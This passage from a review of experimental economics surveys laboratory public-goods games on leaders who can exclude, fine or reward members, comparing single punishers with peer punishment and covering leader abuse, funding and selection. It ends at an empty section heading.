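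Groups also expelled four people in the final round. The groups had nothing to gain by it, and the four had no further rounds to miss. The voters were presumably angry or wanted to make a point.

### Temporary and permanent threats

In the groups that Cinyabuguma and colleagues studied, contributions collapsed as soon as the threat of exclusion ended, so people do not seem to form a habit of contributing while under that threat.

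*Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment* extends that design by letting participants vote on expulsions only once, after round 5 of 15. In one version, they also voted after round 10 on whether to punish the remaining members. The paper reports that this additional threat raised contributions in the rounds before the second vote.

Kopányi-Peuker, Offerman and Sloof (2018), in *Team production benefits from a permanent fear of exclusion*, tested whether the threat of exclusion has to be permanent, using a setting closer to an ordinary workplace. A manager could pay to replace workers in a team whose output depended on its weakest member. The fear of exclusion strongly increased cooperation, and they conclude that teams benefit when that fear is permanent.

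This result contrasts with Croson and colleagues' weakest-link version, where an excluded member's low contribution still held everyone else back. A manager who replaces a worker may get a better one, and the team stays the same size. Replacement may therefore be a stronger power than exclusion when a suitable newcomer is available.

### Later research and the missing comparison

The many works that cite Güth and colleagues, which run to 2025, include no direct replication of the Jena exclusion treatment. Some later experiments are related, but they change several things at once. In van Leeuwen, Ramalingam and colleagues (2015), *Authority and Centrality*, for example, groups of five played on a fixed network. Some members had the authority to distribute the money the group had raised, some occupied a central position, and in certain versions players could exclude others from further participation.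 The effects depended heavily on which kind of power a member had. Dannenberg, Haita-Falah and Zitzelsberger (2019) studied whether groups want exclusion at all in *Voting on the threat of exclusion in a public goods experiment*.

The case for leaders with the power to exclude therefore rests on a large effect in a small number of groups, all from one laboratory, and the result was disappointing when endowments were unequal. The experiments on expulsion by vote make it much more believable that the threat of exclusion raises contributions, but they provide less evidence about what happens when one person controls exclusion.

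Güth and colleagues compared groups with no leader, groups whose leader contributed first, and groups whose leader contributed first and could exclude members. They did not report a version in which the leader contributes at the same time as everyone else and then decides whether to exclude someone, so it is unclear how much of the 83% depends on the leader's example.

The effect of the power to exclude may depend very little on the leader's example. Gürerk and colleagues tested this for leaders who could fine or reward, and found that contributing first added nothing to the effect of the power. The groups in Bonn also reached high contributions without anyone going first. But exclusion is a threat only if the group is worth staying in, so a leader who relies on it may need to set a good example more than a leader who can fine, at least in the first few rounds. If contributions started low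 and stayed low in groups whose leader could exclude but didn't contribute first, that would be strong evidence that the example matters. If they soon reached 80%, that would suggest the example is largely unnecessary once a leader can exclude.

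## Laboratory experiments with leaders who can fine or reward

It is unclear from the exclusion experiments how well one person can police a group, and whether that person also has to set a good example. Experiments with fines provide more evidence on both questions because several compare a single punisher with peer punishment.

Peer punishment, in which group members can fine each other, is a demanding comparison for leaders who can fine because it often raises contributions substantially. Nosenzo and Sefton review the evidence in *Promoting Cooperation* (2014). In an experiment by Fehr and Gächter, participants contributed about 25% of their endowment without fines and 67% with them, and many later experiments found similar gains. But several members may fine the same free rider more than necessary, or each may leave the cost of fining to someone else. Some members also fine contributors.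 A single punisher can't duplicate anyone else's fines, and she knows that nobody else will act if she doesn't, but she may still not bother, or may use the power badly.

### Leaders and peers with equal resources

Gürerk and colleagues ran six versions of the game with 288 students in Aachen, with 12 groups of four in each version. Leaders who could fine or reward received 20 extra points a round. Each point a leader spent on a fine took 3 points from the target, and each point spent on a reward gave the target 3. In the versions where every member had one of these powers, each member received 5 extra points, so the group's total was also 20.

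| Who contributes first | Who can fine or reward | Average contribution (of 20) | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody | 11.3 | 13.7 | 8.8 |
| Leader | Nobody | 9.8 | 12.2 | 7.3 |
| Nobody | Every member can fine | 16.9 | 16.3 | 17.5 |
| Leader | Leader can fine | 13.8 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Nobody | Every member can reward | 15.9 | 16.9 | 14.8 |
| Leader | Leader can reward | 14.5 | 15.3 | 13.6 |

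Leaders who could only set an example did not raise contributions in this experiment. Contributions were 4 units higher, a fifth of the endowment, when leaders could also fine. Gürerk and colleagues don't report a direct test of this difference, but the variation between groups implies a standard error of about 2.6 units, so the true gain could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 9 units. Peer fines produced the highest contributions, although the gap between 16.9 and 13.8 units could also be due to chance (p = 0.106).

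The effect of fines is clearer over time. Contributions fell by about 5 units between the first and second halves in both versions where no one had any power. They held steady when the leader could fine and rose slightly when everyone could. In the last ten rounds, groups with a fining leader contributed almost twice as much as groups whose leader had no power.

Fines raised earnings much less. Not counting the 5 extra points each, members earned 26.6 points a round with a fining leader and 25.9 with a powerless one. In groups without a leader, members earned 27.6 with peer fines and 26.8 without them. The fines used up roughly 70% of what the groups gained by contributing more.

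The experiment can't quite establish that a leader's example adds nothing to the effect of fines, because in the groups with peer fines, nobody contributed first and four people could fine instead of one. If contributing first helps and giving only one person the power to fine hurts, the two effects could cancel out. Separating them would take a seventh version, in which the leader can fine but contributes at the same time as everyone else.

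### One punisher or many

O'Gorman, Henrich and van Vugt (2009), in *Constraining free-riding in public goods games*, found that one punisher could sustain cooperation as well as four. They had 136 students at the University of Kent play in groups of four, reshuffled after every round. Everyone first played six rounds without fines. In the next six, some students played in groups where every member could fine the others, some played in groups where only one randomly selected member could fine, and the rest continued without fines.

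Students contributed an estimated 6.2 units (out of 20) more under peer punishment, and 5.5 units more with a single punisher, than students who never had fines. The difference between the two is well within the margin of error. Single punishers caused less waste, and members of their groups earned about 6 units more than members under peer punishment. Students in both kinds of group still earned less than those without fines, at least over six rounds.

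The single punishers had little to gain personally from fining free riders. Nobody knew who had imposed a fine, and because groups were reshuffled, other people would probably benefit if a free rider reformed. The single punishers still used 57% of their opportunities to fine someone, compared with 39% under peer punishment. This supports the idea that many people will pay to punish free riders even without expecting a return. The results on contributions are less certain than the number of participants suggests, because reshuffling allowed everyone in a session to influence everyone else, and there were only six sessions across the three conditions.

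Nosenzo and Sefton's own experiment had quite different results. In Nottingham, 50 groups of three played ten rounds with a marginal return of two-thirds. Contributions averaged 43% of the endowment without fines and 89% when all members could fine each other. When only one randomly selected member could fine, they averaged 55%, which was not significantly higher than without fines.

The single punishers in Nottingham had good reason to fine free riders, even though each point taken from the target cost the punisher a point. A complete free rider gained only 20 points a round, which the punisher could cancel by giving up 21. If the free rider then switched to full contributions, the punisher would earn 40 more points in every later round.

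Some punishers used this opportunity well. In four of the ten groups with a single punisher, members contributed everything about as often as in the groups with peer fines. The other six resembled groups without fines. Nine of the ten groups with peer fines succeeded.

One possible reason is that peer punishment reduces the risk of relying on the wrong punisher. If 40% of people are willing and able to police a group, a single punisher chosen at random will succeed 40% of the time, but 78% of groups of three will contain at least one such person. The groups in Aachen also fit this pattern, since contributions varied more between groups with a fining leader than between groups with peer fines.

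Other experiments have made the same comparison. Nosenzo and Sefton report one by Carpenter and colleagues, in which peer punishment again did better. Grieco, Faillo and Zarri (2017), in *Enforcing Cooperation in Public Goods Games*, tested several kinds of single punisher with 276 students in Trento, in groups of four that played 20 rounds. These are the average contributions where figures are available for both arrangements:

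| Experiment | Single punisher | Peer punishment | Central punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nosenzo and Sefton | Same person throughout | 89% | 55% |
| Gürerk and colleagues | Same person throughout | 85% | 69% |
| Carpenter and colleagues | Same person throughout | 56% | 33% |
| Grieco and colleagues | New person each round | 42% | 45% |

Nosenzo and Sefton suggest that a bad punisher does less damage if someone else takes over in the next round. The table is consistent with this, and so is the result from Kent, where the role also changed every round. But the Trento groups are weak evidence, because peer fines did not work there either. Groups with peer fines contributed no more than additional groups without fines.

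Rotation can't be the whole explanation. In *Group leaders establish cooperative norms that persist in subsequent interactions* (Harrell, 2019), leaders kept their role for nine rounds, and the 28 groups whose leader could fine members contributed almost the same amount as the 27 groups whose members could fine each other. At any given level of contributions, members with a leader earned about 8 units more because their groups wasted less on fines.

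*Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* (Fischer, Grechenig and Meier, 2016) also found no difference when everyone could see exactly what others had contributed. Most contributions in both kinds of group were close to the maximum, so neither could do much better than the other.

Groups with a single, randomly chosen punisher sometimes contribute as much as groups with peer punishment, but none of these experiments found that they contribute significantly more. The main advantage of a single punisher is that groups often spend less on fines.

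### Fines on people who contribute

Antisocial punishment should be rarer when only one person can fine, since a leader whom nobody can fine has no reason to retaliate against fines or try to pre-empt them. The Aachen results support this. Among leaders' fines, 3.3% went to someone who had contributed more than the person who fined them, compared with 13.3% of peers' fines.

In Trento, by contrast, fines on people who had contributed as much as the punisher or more made up a larger share of all fine points when one randomly selected member could fine (30%) than under peer punishment (19.5%). Grieco and colleagues looked for signs of revenge but found that people who had just been fined did not direct a larger share of their own fines at contributors.

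These figures may differ partly because of how experimenters count antisocial punishment. Under the usual definition, whether a fine is antisocial depends partly on what the punisher contributed. Any fine imposed by a leader who contributes nothing counts as antisocial, even if the target is another free rider, while a leader who contributes everything can punish antisocially only by fining another full contributor. Leaders in Aachen gave more than their followers on average, so they had fewer opportunities to fine someone who had given more than they had.

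Comparing the target with the group's average avoids this problem, but the evidence still conflicts. Nosenzo and Sefton found that single punishers fined above-average contributors more often than peers did, and that these contributors tended to give less afterwards. Fischer and colleagues found such fines under peer but not central punishment.

The two experiments differ in what the punisher had at stake. In the Nottingham experiment, the punisher was an ordinary contributor whom nobody could fine. Nosenzo and Sefton point out that peers can discipline someone who misuses fines, but a single punisher lacks that check. In the experiment by Fischer and colleagues, the punisher received a share of the pot but could not contribute to it, so a generous member could not make her look selfish by comparison. Protection from retaliation seems to remove both a motive for antisocial punishment and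 a restraint on it, and which effect is larger may depend on who holds the power.

### When contributions are hard to see

Fischer and colleagues mainly wanted to study punishers who might be misinformed. In Bonn, 240 students played 30 rounds in groups of five. Four members contributed, and the fifth was the only punisher in half of the groups and a bystander in the rest. After each round, everyone saw a report of each person's contribution. Depending on the version of the experiment, each report was correct 100%, 75% or 50% of the time. A false report showed a different amount, chosen at random.

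At the middle level of accuracy, 75%, at least one of the four contributors' reports is false in 68% of rounds. At 50% accuracy, the figure is 94%. A false report can make a member who contributed everything appear to have contributed nothing, and the punisher has no way to check.

Under a single punisher, contributions fell with each drop in the accuracy of reports. At 75% accuracy, groups with peer punishment contributed more in the last 15 rounds than groups with a single punisher, but only because their members fined each other much more heavily in the first 15 rounds. Total earnings did not differ significantly. At 50% accuracy, the two arrangements did not differ significantly on any of these measures.

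Single punishers avoided the early escalation of fines, but they did not sustain cooperation any better. The experiment had only eight groups in each version, so it could have missed moderate differences, but it provides no evidence that putting one person in charge makes up for poor information.

### Giving the power to the highest contributor

Single punishers in Trento were most successful when they earned the position by contributing. In 14 groups, only the member who contributed most in a round could fine the others that round, with ties broken at random. Members of these groups contributed an average of 13.3 of their 20 tokens, compared with 9.0 when the punisher was a randomly selected member.

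Grieco and colleagues tested whether this rule works by giving power to the most public-spirited person. They let the highest contributor keep the power for four rounds. The new punishers had contributed 18.3 tokens on average in the round that won them the position, but they gave only 6.0 in the three rounds that followed. Average contributions for the whole group were also higher in the rounds that decided who would hold the power (13.1 tokens) than in the others (7.4). Over all 20 rounds, these groups did no better than those with a random punisher.

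Many of the top contributors were evidently competing for the position. Nobody could fine the person who held it, but this protection alone was not much of an attraction. In another version, where the highest contributor was safe from fines but a randomly selected member had the power to impose them, contributions averaged only 7.8 tokens. Grieco and colleagues conclude that people were willing to pay for the chance to fine others.

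The punishers who kept their power for four rounds also directed 45% of their fine points at people who had contributed as much as they had or more, in large part because they contributed so little themselves. Some of them may have been trying to make others contribute while temporarily holding back their own contributions, which is unattractive but different from trying to undermine cooperation.

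Selecting the highest contributor as the punisher helped only when the punisher had to win the position again in every round. Members earned more under this rule than under peer punishment, but not significantly more than with a single punisher chosen at random, partly because the randomly chosen punishers spent less on fines.

### What a good example adds to the power to fine

In Aachen, followers followed a leader's example less closely when she could fine or reward them. When a leader with neither power gave one more unit, each follower gave about 0.40 more, compared with 0.24 for leaders who could fine and 0.15 for leaders who could reward. The average correlation between leaders' and followers' contributions within a group was 0.75 with neither power, 0.50 with fines and 0.21 with rewards. Followers in groups with fines or rewards were also giving closer to the maximum, so they had less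 room to give more when the leader did.

A later experiment seems to contradict this, but both results could easily be true. In *Can Leading by Example Alone Improve Cooperation?*, Zhang, Elvis and colleagues (2024) had 160 Chinese students play 32 rounds in groups of four, with ten groups in each version. The correlation between leaders' and followers' contributions was 0.90 when leaders could only set an example and 0.92 when they could also fine. These correlations compare the averages of different groups, so they show that groups with generous leaders also had generous followers. They don't show that followers responded when their leader's contribution changed from one round to the next.

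The groups in Bonn provide better evidence that a leader doesn't need to set an example. The single punisher there couldn't contribute, so she couldn't set one, but the members still contributed close to the maximum when reports were accurate.

A leader who contributes can still help or harm the group through how much she gives. Harrell's leaders contributed at the same time as everyone else, so their followers could respond only in the next round. For each additional unit the leader gave, followers then gave about 0.18 units more, after accounting for the group's average. A randomly picked member of a group with peer fines had less influence. Because leaders chose how much to give, some of this association may have other causes, such as leaders and followers responding to the same events.

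*The Dynamics of Prosocial Leadership* makes a stronger case, because it compares leaders with different motives. Harrell and Simpson (2016) gave the sole power to fine either to a prosocial person, who cared about others' outcomes, or to someone who mainly cared about their own. Prosocial leaders contributed more after gaining the power, while the self-interested leaders contributed less. Leaders' behavior influenced their followers, and groups with prosocial leaders contributed substantially more. Harrell and Simpson say that prosocial leaders also did better than peer punishment, but Gürerk and colleagues describe the same comparison as showing no difference. The contrast between the two kinds of leader is the safer finding, though the leaders' examples may not entirely explain it, since prosocial leaders could also have used fines differently.

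A leader's example might also make followers more willing to accept a fine. In Aachen, followers fined by a leader raised their next contribution by 1.17 units for each point she had spent on the fine, compared with 0.35 for each point spent by peers. Gürerk and colleagues suggest that a leader who has already risked her own money has more authority to demand the same of others.

Some indirect evidence supports this. Harrell found no significant difference between the effects of leaders' and peers' fines in groups where nobody contributed first. In Bonn, where the punisher contributed nothing, fines raised the next contribution of members who had contributed less than average by 2.3 units under central punishment and 2.5 under peer punishment. Only the Aachen experiment, in which leaders contributed first, found that leaders' fines worked better than peers'. But the experiments differ in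 other ways, and fined followers in Aachen may have had more room to increase their contributions than fined members of the more cooperative peer groups.

Harrell also tested whether a leader's influence lasts. After the rounds with fines, participants played a single anonymous round in which nobody could be fined. Followers gave about half a unit more in this round for each additional unit the leader had given in the last round with fines. For a random peer, the increase was 0.13 units, which is not significantly different from zero. Followers seem to have kept giving what they were used to giving, since the leader's contributions no longer predicted theirs once Harrell accounted for this habit.

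This compares followers of generous leaders with followers of selfish ones. It doesn't show that overall contributions stayed high once the fines were gone, and it is compatible with the collapse that Cinyabuguma and colleagues saw when the threat of expulsion ended.

### Rewards

Leaders who can choose between rewards and fines usually prefer rewards at first. In *Motivating Teammates*, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2009) had leaders make this choice before each of three phases of ten rounds. For the first phase, 19 of 20 leaders chose rewards. By the third phase, most had switched to fines, and those who had seen more free riding were more likely to switch.

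Contributions rose immediately after a leader switched to fines and stayed higher, while they gradually declined under leaders who continued to use rewards. The leaders chose whether to switch, so the two sets of groups already differed. Contributions also often recover when experimenters restart a game, even if nothing else has changed. But the groups that stayed with rewards also started a new phase, and they had generally had fewer free riders beforehand, so the fines themselves probably made a difference.

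In the Aachen experiment, leaders who could reward did about as well as leaders who could fine. Zhang and colleagues found the same. Both powers raised contributions well above those of groups with a powerless leader, and the difference between fines and rewards was not significant. These results suggest that rewards did poorly in Jena because the reward there was so weak. A leader in Aachen could give each of her three followers up to 20 points in a round, more than the 12 points a follower gave up by contributing everything.

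Rewards have to be paid much more often than fines. The sample sizes in Gürerk and colleagues' regressions imply that followers received a reward in about 75% of rounds but a fine in only 13%. Leaders spent 10.2 of their 20 extra points a round on rewards and 1.6 on fines. This has a large effect on who benefits:

| Leader's power | Leader's earnings | Each follower's earnings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4 | 26.3 |
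| Can fine | 45.8 | 26.9 |
| Can reward | 40.0 | 38.4 |

Leaders who could fine earned more than their followers mainly because they kept most of their extra 20 points. Without those points, they would have earned 25.8, slightly less than their followers. Followers gained a great deal from rewards only because each point the leader spent gave them 3.

Outside the laboratory, few rewards are worth three times what they cost the giver. In Nottingham, when each reward was worth only what it cost, contributions averaged 45% if every member could reward and 56% if only one could, compared with 43% without rewards or fines. Neither increase was statistically significant.

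### Why the gains look smaller than with exclusion

Groups whose leader could fine contributed 69% of their endowment in Aachen, about 12 percentage points more than leaderless groups there. In Jena, groups whose leader could exclude members contributed 43 points more than leaderless groups. Both estimates are too imprecise to establish that exclusion is the stronger power. The data are compatible with a gain of up to about 37 points from fining in Aachen and as little as 27 from exclusion in Jena.

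Fines might have had less effect in these experiments for several reasons. The leaders in Aachen had to pay to impose fines, and they usually fined no one. Followers who gave less than the leader lost about 5 points to fines on average, which cancels the gain from withholding 8 units, although larger shortfalls drew larger fines.

The leaders in Aachen also couldn't recognise a persistent free rider, because the computer listed followers in a new random order each round, whereas followers in Jena kept the same number. The leaderless groups in Aachen already contributed 57%, compared with 40% in Jena, so leaders there had less room to raise contributions.

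Exclusion may have an advantage over fines, because being shut out of a group can hurt in ways that losing money does not. To test this, an experimenter would have to compare exclusion with a fine that takes the same amount from the follower. In a group of four with an endowment of 20 and a marginal return of 0.4, a follower barred from a fully cooperative group for one round loses 12 points. The matching fine would therefore be 12 points, imposed at the same time and at the same cost to the leader. None of the experiments described here makes this comparison.

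Fines can produce contributions as high as those in Jena. The punishers in Bonn paid the same price for fines as the leaders in Aachen, gained the same 8 points a round when a free rider started contributing everything, and were also unable to track individual members from round to round. Yet contributions in their groups came close to the maximum when the reports were accurate.

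## Laboratory experiments on how leaders gain, fund and abuse their power

In most of these experiments, a random draw decided who could fine or exclude people, and the experimenter supplied any money the leader needed. Outside the laboratory, followers may refuse to accept a leader or to pay for her. They have good reason to be careful, because a leader who can make everyone else contribute may stop contributing herself. The groups in Jena that voted to keep a leader with exclusion power had already watched her for 16 rounds, so their votes provide little evidence about whether people would give a leader that power initially.

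### Handing over the power to fine

In *Building the Leviathan*, Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016) let group members decide who should hold the power to fine. In Maastricht, 350 students played 20 rounds in groups of five, with an endowment of 20 units and α = 0.3. Each member had a power of 1, so each unit they spent on a fine took 1 unit from the target. From the third round on, members of 27 groups could give some or all of their power to others before contributing. A member who received all of another's power then took 2 units from the target for each unit spent.

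With α = 0.3, a member who contributes nothing instead of everything gains 14 units. A punisher with a power of 1 could not cancel this gain alone, because punishers could spend at most 10 units on a fine. With a power of 2, she could cancel it by spending 7. Members who did not want to fine anyone themselves could therefore, at no direct cost, make someone else's fines strong enough to deter free riders.

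Contributions started at about half the endowment in all groups. They fell by about 0.28 units a round in 16 groups that could not transfer power and rose slightly in the groups that could. Another 27 groups were each assigned, round by round, the transfers made in one of the groups that could transfer power. Power became just as concentrated in these 27 groups, but their members had no say in who received it, and their contributions did not rise.

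This is a clever way to test whether the choice of leader matters, although the evidence on contributions is a little indirect. Gross and colleagues compare each kind of group with groups that had no transfers, and only voluntary transfers made a significant difference to contributions. They compare the two kinds directly on earnings, which improved faster when members chose for themselves.

At the first opportunity, 37% of participants gave away some power. Most of them spent little on fines, and they tended to give power to members who contributed well and fined free riders. The recipients then spent even more on fines, so powerful members tended to earn less than the rest of their group. Free riders seem to have expected to be fined, because members contributed more as soon as power became more concentrated, in addition to any response to earlier fines.

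Cooperation increased in 17 of the 27 groups and declined in the other ten. Both kinds of group started with similar contributions and transferred similar amounts of power for most of the game. But the groups where cooperation increased more often gave the most power to whoever had been most willing to fine free riders. Gross and colleagues sorted the groups by their results, so the increase in cooperation could have caused part of this difference.

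### When people prefer a single punisher

Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2015), in *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, divided 330 people in Bonn into 30 populations, each with ten members and one authority who kept that role for all 32 rounds. Every four rounds, the members could move between a group without fines, a group with peer punishment and a group where only the authority could fine.

The authority paid nothing to impose fines, since the other members of her group covered the cost. She earned the average of what her members earned before fines, so she gained when they contributed more and could not enrich herself at their expense. After each round, the members and the authority saw reports of what people in their group had contributed. Each report was correct 100%, 90% or 50% of the time, depending on the version of the experiment.

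Selfish members would never pay to fine each other, but an authority who fines for free can credibly threaten to do so. Nicklisch and colleagues therefore predicted that all ten members would join her if reports were at least 90% accurate. But in the first four rounds, only 7% to 21% of participants chose the authority, and most preferred to have no fines.

Over the whole game, peer punishment was the most popular choice when reports were always correct. The authority was narrowly the most popular at 90% accuracy, and the group without fines was at 50%.

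The likely reason is that peers fined low contributors more than was needed to deter them. Such large fines hardly matter if reports are always correct, because people can avoid them by contributing. But when 10% of reports are false, a group of five gets at least one false report in 41% of rounds, and contributors can't protect themselves from the resulting fines. At this level of accuracy, authorities fined roughly the amount needed to deter low contributions, and almost never fined someone whose reported contribution was above the typical level.

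But members joined an authority only if she used her power well. When reports were 90% accurate, five of the ten authorities fined contributors less than peers did, and most members of those populations had joined the authority by the last four rounds. The other five authorities attracted almost nobody. When reports were always correct, even the better authorities did not attract a majority. These comparisons involve very few populations, but the pattern at 90% also appears when Nicklisch and colleagues measure the authorities' behaviour on a continuous scale.

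Fischer and colleagues found no clear advantage for a single punisher when a quarter of reports were false. Their participants could not leave a bad punisher, which may partly explain the difference.

### Paying for the leader's fines

If a leader's fines benefit everyone, each follower would prefer that someone else fund them. Ozono, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game*, tested what happens when the leader depends on followers' voluntary payments. They ran 15 rounds with 270 Japanese students in groups of one leader and five followers. Each follower had 100 tokens and contributed all or none of them to a pot that was doubled and shared among the followers only.

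In 27 groups, each follower then decided whether to give the leader another 20 tokens. The leader also had 20 tokens of her own and could keep whatever she did not spend on fines. Each token she spent on a fine took 2 tokens from the person fined. In 18 other groups, the experimenters gave the leader 120 tokens a round, the amount she would have had if every follower had given her tokens.

Eight of the 27 groups with a follower-funded leader contributed more than 80% on average, compared with none of the other 18 groups. The difference in average contributions between the two kinds of group was not significant, because many groups with a follower-funded leader contributed little.

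The leader's incentives probably mattered more than whether her funding came from followers. Leaders received nothing from the pot, so a leader with guaranteed funding lost money whenever she fined someone and gained nothing if that person then contributed more. Leaders who relied on their followers for funding could hope that good results would bring in more support. A share of the pot might have given leaders with guaranteed funding a similar incentive. Among farmers in Uganda, elected monitors achieved high cooperation without such payments. Ozono and colleagues think this may be because some participants knew each other and cared about their reputations.

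Relying on followers for support also creates a new temptation for selfish leaders, who might concentrate on extracting that support rather than contributions to the pot. A follower gains 60 tokens by not contributing, and because leaders must spend in steps of 20, a leader has to spend 40 on fines to cancel that gain. A follower gains only 20 tokens by refusing to support the leader, and the leader can more than cancel that by spending 20. A leader with full support earns 220 tokens a round before paying for any fines, whether or not her followers contribute.

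Five leaders fined people who had not paid them but never fined those who had paid them and contributed nothing to the pot. These leaders earned 43 tokens a round more than their followers. Seven leaders fined only people who had not contributed to the pot. Followers gave them little support, so they could not afford strong fines. The ten leaders who fined both kinds of free rider received the most support, and their groups contributed the most. They earned only 5 tokens more than their followers.

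This last comparison does not prove that fining both kinds of free rider is the best strategy, because Ozono and colleagues classified the leaders afterwards, by which kinds they had fined at least once. Leaders who fined more often were more likely to end up in the successful category, those who had fined both kinds, and leaders with more support could afford to fine more often.

### Punishers who exempt themselves

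*Abuse of power* (Hoeft and Mill, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that central punishment invites abuse. In Bonn, 384 participants played 30 rounds in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and α = 0.5. Only one randomly chosen member of each group could fine others, and she kept this power throughout. Fines cost her nothing, and she could not keep any of her fining budget.

Half the punishers could take up to 30 tokens a round from the other three members, exactly enough to remove the 10 tokens each could gain by free riding. The other half could take up to 120 tokens, enough to wipe out everyone else's earnings. Hoeft and Mill also varied whether followers saw each person's contribution or only the group's total.

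By the study's definition, a punisher abuses her power when she fines someone who contributed more than she did. In 30 rounds, 83% of punishers did this at least once, which is a low bar, but about 60% did it in more than ten rounds.

| Fining power | Followers see each contribution | Abused power in more than 10 rounds | Punisher's average contribution | Followers' average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
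| 30 tokens | No | 71% | 8.3 | 15.3 |
| 30 tokens | Yes | 54% | 9.5 | 16.6 |
| 120 tokens | No | 79% | 7.5 | 16.0 |
| 120 tokens | Yes | 42% | 12.3 | 16.9 |

The abuse became worse over time in every version except the one that combined strong fines with visible contributions. Some of these punishers may have been trying to raise everyone's contributions step by step, planning to raise their own once the others had improved, but then the abuse should have faded as contributions rose.

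Although the punishers were hypocritical, they were effective. They consistently fined the lowest contributors, and followers contributed about 80% of their endowment on average. Followers responded strongly to fines but hardly at all to the punisher's own contributions, which agrees with the earlier evidence that setting a good example adds little when a leader can already fine people.

The average contributions imply that punishers earned about 40 tokens a round and followers about 33 before fines. Each follower would have earned 3.4 tokens more if the punisher had contributed as much as the followers did. Hoeft and Mill did not run groups without a punisher, so it isn't clear whether followers would have been better off without one.

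Visible contributions substantially reduced abuse by punishers with 120 tokens, but made no clear difference among those with 30. Hoeft and Mill had expected transparency to have less effect on more powerful punishers, so this result needs replication. Followers could not remove or fine the punisher, so any effect must have come from something like shame or a sense of responsibility.

Visibility doesn't always reduce embezzlement. Hoeft and Mill describe an experiment by Khadjavi and colleagues in which an official embezzled more when everyone could see what was happening in all the groups.

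### Leaders who could take everything

A leader who divides the group's earnings can abuse her power more directly, by keeping the money. Van der Heijden, Potters and Sefton (2008), in *Hierarchy, Opportunism in Teams*, had 80 students in Tilburg play 15 rounds in teams of four. In each round, a student could work, which cost 120 points, or shirk. One worker produced 60 points for the team, two produced 240, three 540 and four 960. In ten teams, members automatically shared the output equally. In the other ten, a leader saw who had worked and divided the output however she liked.

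Teams with a leader produced 682 points a round on average, compared with 314 in the teams that shared equally. Seven of the ten leaders began by dividing the output equally among those who had worked and giving nothing to shirkers. Most of their teams then worked at full capacity until near the end. The other three leaders divided the first round's output unequally. Two of their teams soon collapsed, but the third recovered after its leader started paying all workers equally.

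Followers also earned more than members of teams without a leader, 186 points a round compared with 146, although this difference is only marginally significant. Leaders earned 239 points a round.

Most of the leaders were less fair than they first appeared. Six of them took a round's whole output, one in round 11, one in round 13 and four in round 14. Their followers almost never worked again.

Van der Heijden and colleagues explain this with a model in which some leaders are truly fair and the rest are opportunists. If the whole team works, each follower gives up 120 points and receives 240 if the leader shares, or nothing if she doesn't, so working is worthwhile if the leader is at least 50% likely to share. If there is only one round, opportunists never share, so at least half of all leaders must be fair for working to be worthwhile.

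With two rounds, followers have enough reason to work if a quarter of leaders are fair. If a third of the opportunists share in the first round, hoping to take everything in the second, then half of all leaders share in the first round, which makes working worthwhile. Half of those who shared are fair, so followers have just enough reason to work again. Each additional round halves the required proportion of fair leaders. With 15 rounds, about one in 33,000 would be enough in theory.

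An opportunistic leader can take everything only once before her followers stop working, so she does best to wait. Her restraint can last a long time, but only while her followers have future work to withhold.

### How much power workers were willing to give

Leaders can also use this power well while their followers gain little. In *Team Incentives and Leadership*, Drouvelis, Nosenzo and Sefton studied 46 teams, each with four workers and a leader who did no work. Over ten rounds, equally productive workers supplied 30% of the maximum effort when they shared the output equally and 76% when the leader divided it. When two workers were twice as productive as the other two, the corresponding figures were 31% and 70%. Inequality seems to have weakened exclusion in the experiment by Levati and colleagues, but it evidently did not weaken the leader's power here, perhaps because a leader who divides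 the output can adjust each person's reward.

In the teams with equal productivity, workers earned 391 points a round without a leader and 430 with one, a difference that could be due to chance. The leader's earnings rose from 300 to 687. She kept about a fifth of the output, an equal share among five people. But the workers bore the whole cost of producing it, so she received about 70% of the team's net gain.

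Drouvelis and colleagues then asked 39 new teams how much of the output their leader should control. Before each of three blocks of ten rounds, every worker chose a share from 0% to 100%, in steps of 20 percentage points, and the computer applied a randomly selected worker's choice. With equal productivity, the average choice rose from 29% in the first block to 45% in the third. With unequal productivity, it stayed around 30%. The most common choice in every block was to give the leader no control.

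The incentives in this experiment show why a moderate share might have been best for the workers. Each token of effort costs a worker 30 points and produces 60 for the team. If the leader controls a share *s* of the output, the worker automatically gets back 15(1 − *s*) points. The leader has 60*s* points with which to make up the difference, so she can make effort worthwhile only if

60*s* + 15(1 − *s*) ≥ 30, which simplifies to *s* ≥ 1/3.

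A share of 20% is therefore too small, while 40% is enough. If everyone works at full effort and the leader pays just enough to make this worthwhile, the outcomes are:

| Share the leader controls | Each worker earns | Leader earns |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 570 | 420 |
| 100% | 300 | 1,500 |

So workers had good reason to limit the leader's power, but many gave her none and missed out on a large potential gain. The actual leaders were more generous than this calculation assumes, though workers in these teams were again no better off with a leader than without one.

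Drouvelis and colleagues describe a similar reluctance in an experiment by Hamman, Weber and Woon. Groups provided much more of the public good when one person set everyone's contributions, but too few members were willing to give up that decision.

### Retaliation and removal

When everyone can fine, someone who has been fined can fine back. Nicklisch and colleagues cite Nikiforakis (2008), *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, among the experiments in which retaliation weakened peer punishment. They note that Kamei and Putterman did not find this effect in general, so whether retaliation weakens peer punishment seems to depend on the setting.

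Concentrating power should make retaliation less attractive, because a follower who fines a strong leader risks a much heavier fine in return. Followers who can't fine the leader at all need another way to resist. If they stop contributing, they hurt one another as well as the leader.

Van Leeuwen and colleagues ran an experiment in which groups could vote to exclude a leader who controlled the pot. Groups played five rounds, with 50 points per member in each round and a marginal return of 0.6. These leaders initially contributed as much as everyone else, but when the rules allowed exclusion, their groups often excluded them very early.

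Van Leeuwen and colleagues conclude that followers resent this kind of authority. But the leaders in their experiment had to return the same amount to every other member, so they could not reward contributors or punish free riders. They could also keep the pot for themselves, so the group risked losing its contributions for little benefit. With only five rounds to play, it was reasonable to remove these leaders early. Followers might be more tolerant of a leader who could punish free riders.

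Groups were much more tolerant of members who held the network together, even though these members contributed less than others. One reason could be that the group would lose more by excluding them. If everyone contributes fully and the group shares the pot equally, each member earns 150 points in a group of five and 120 in a group of four. Excluding the central member would split the remaining four into pairs, and each would earn 60.

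### Safeguards that kept power useful

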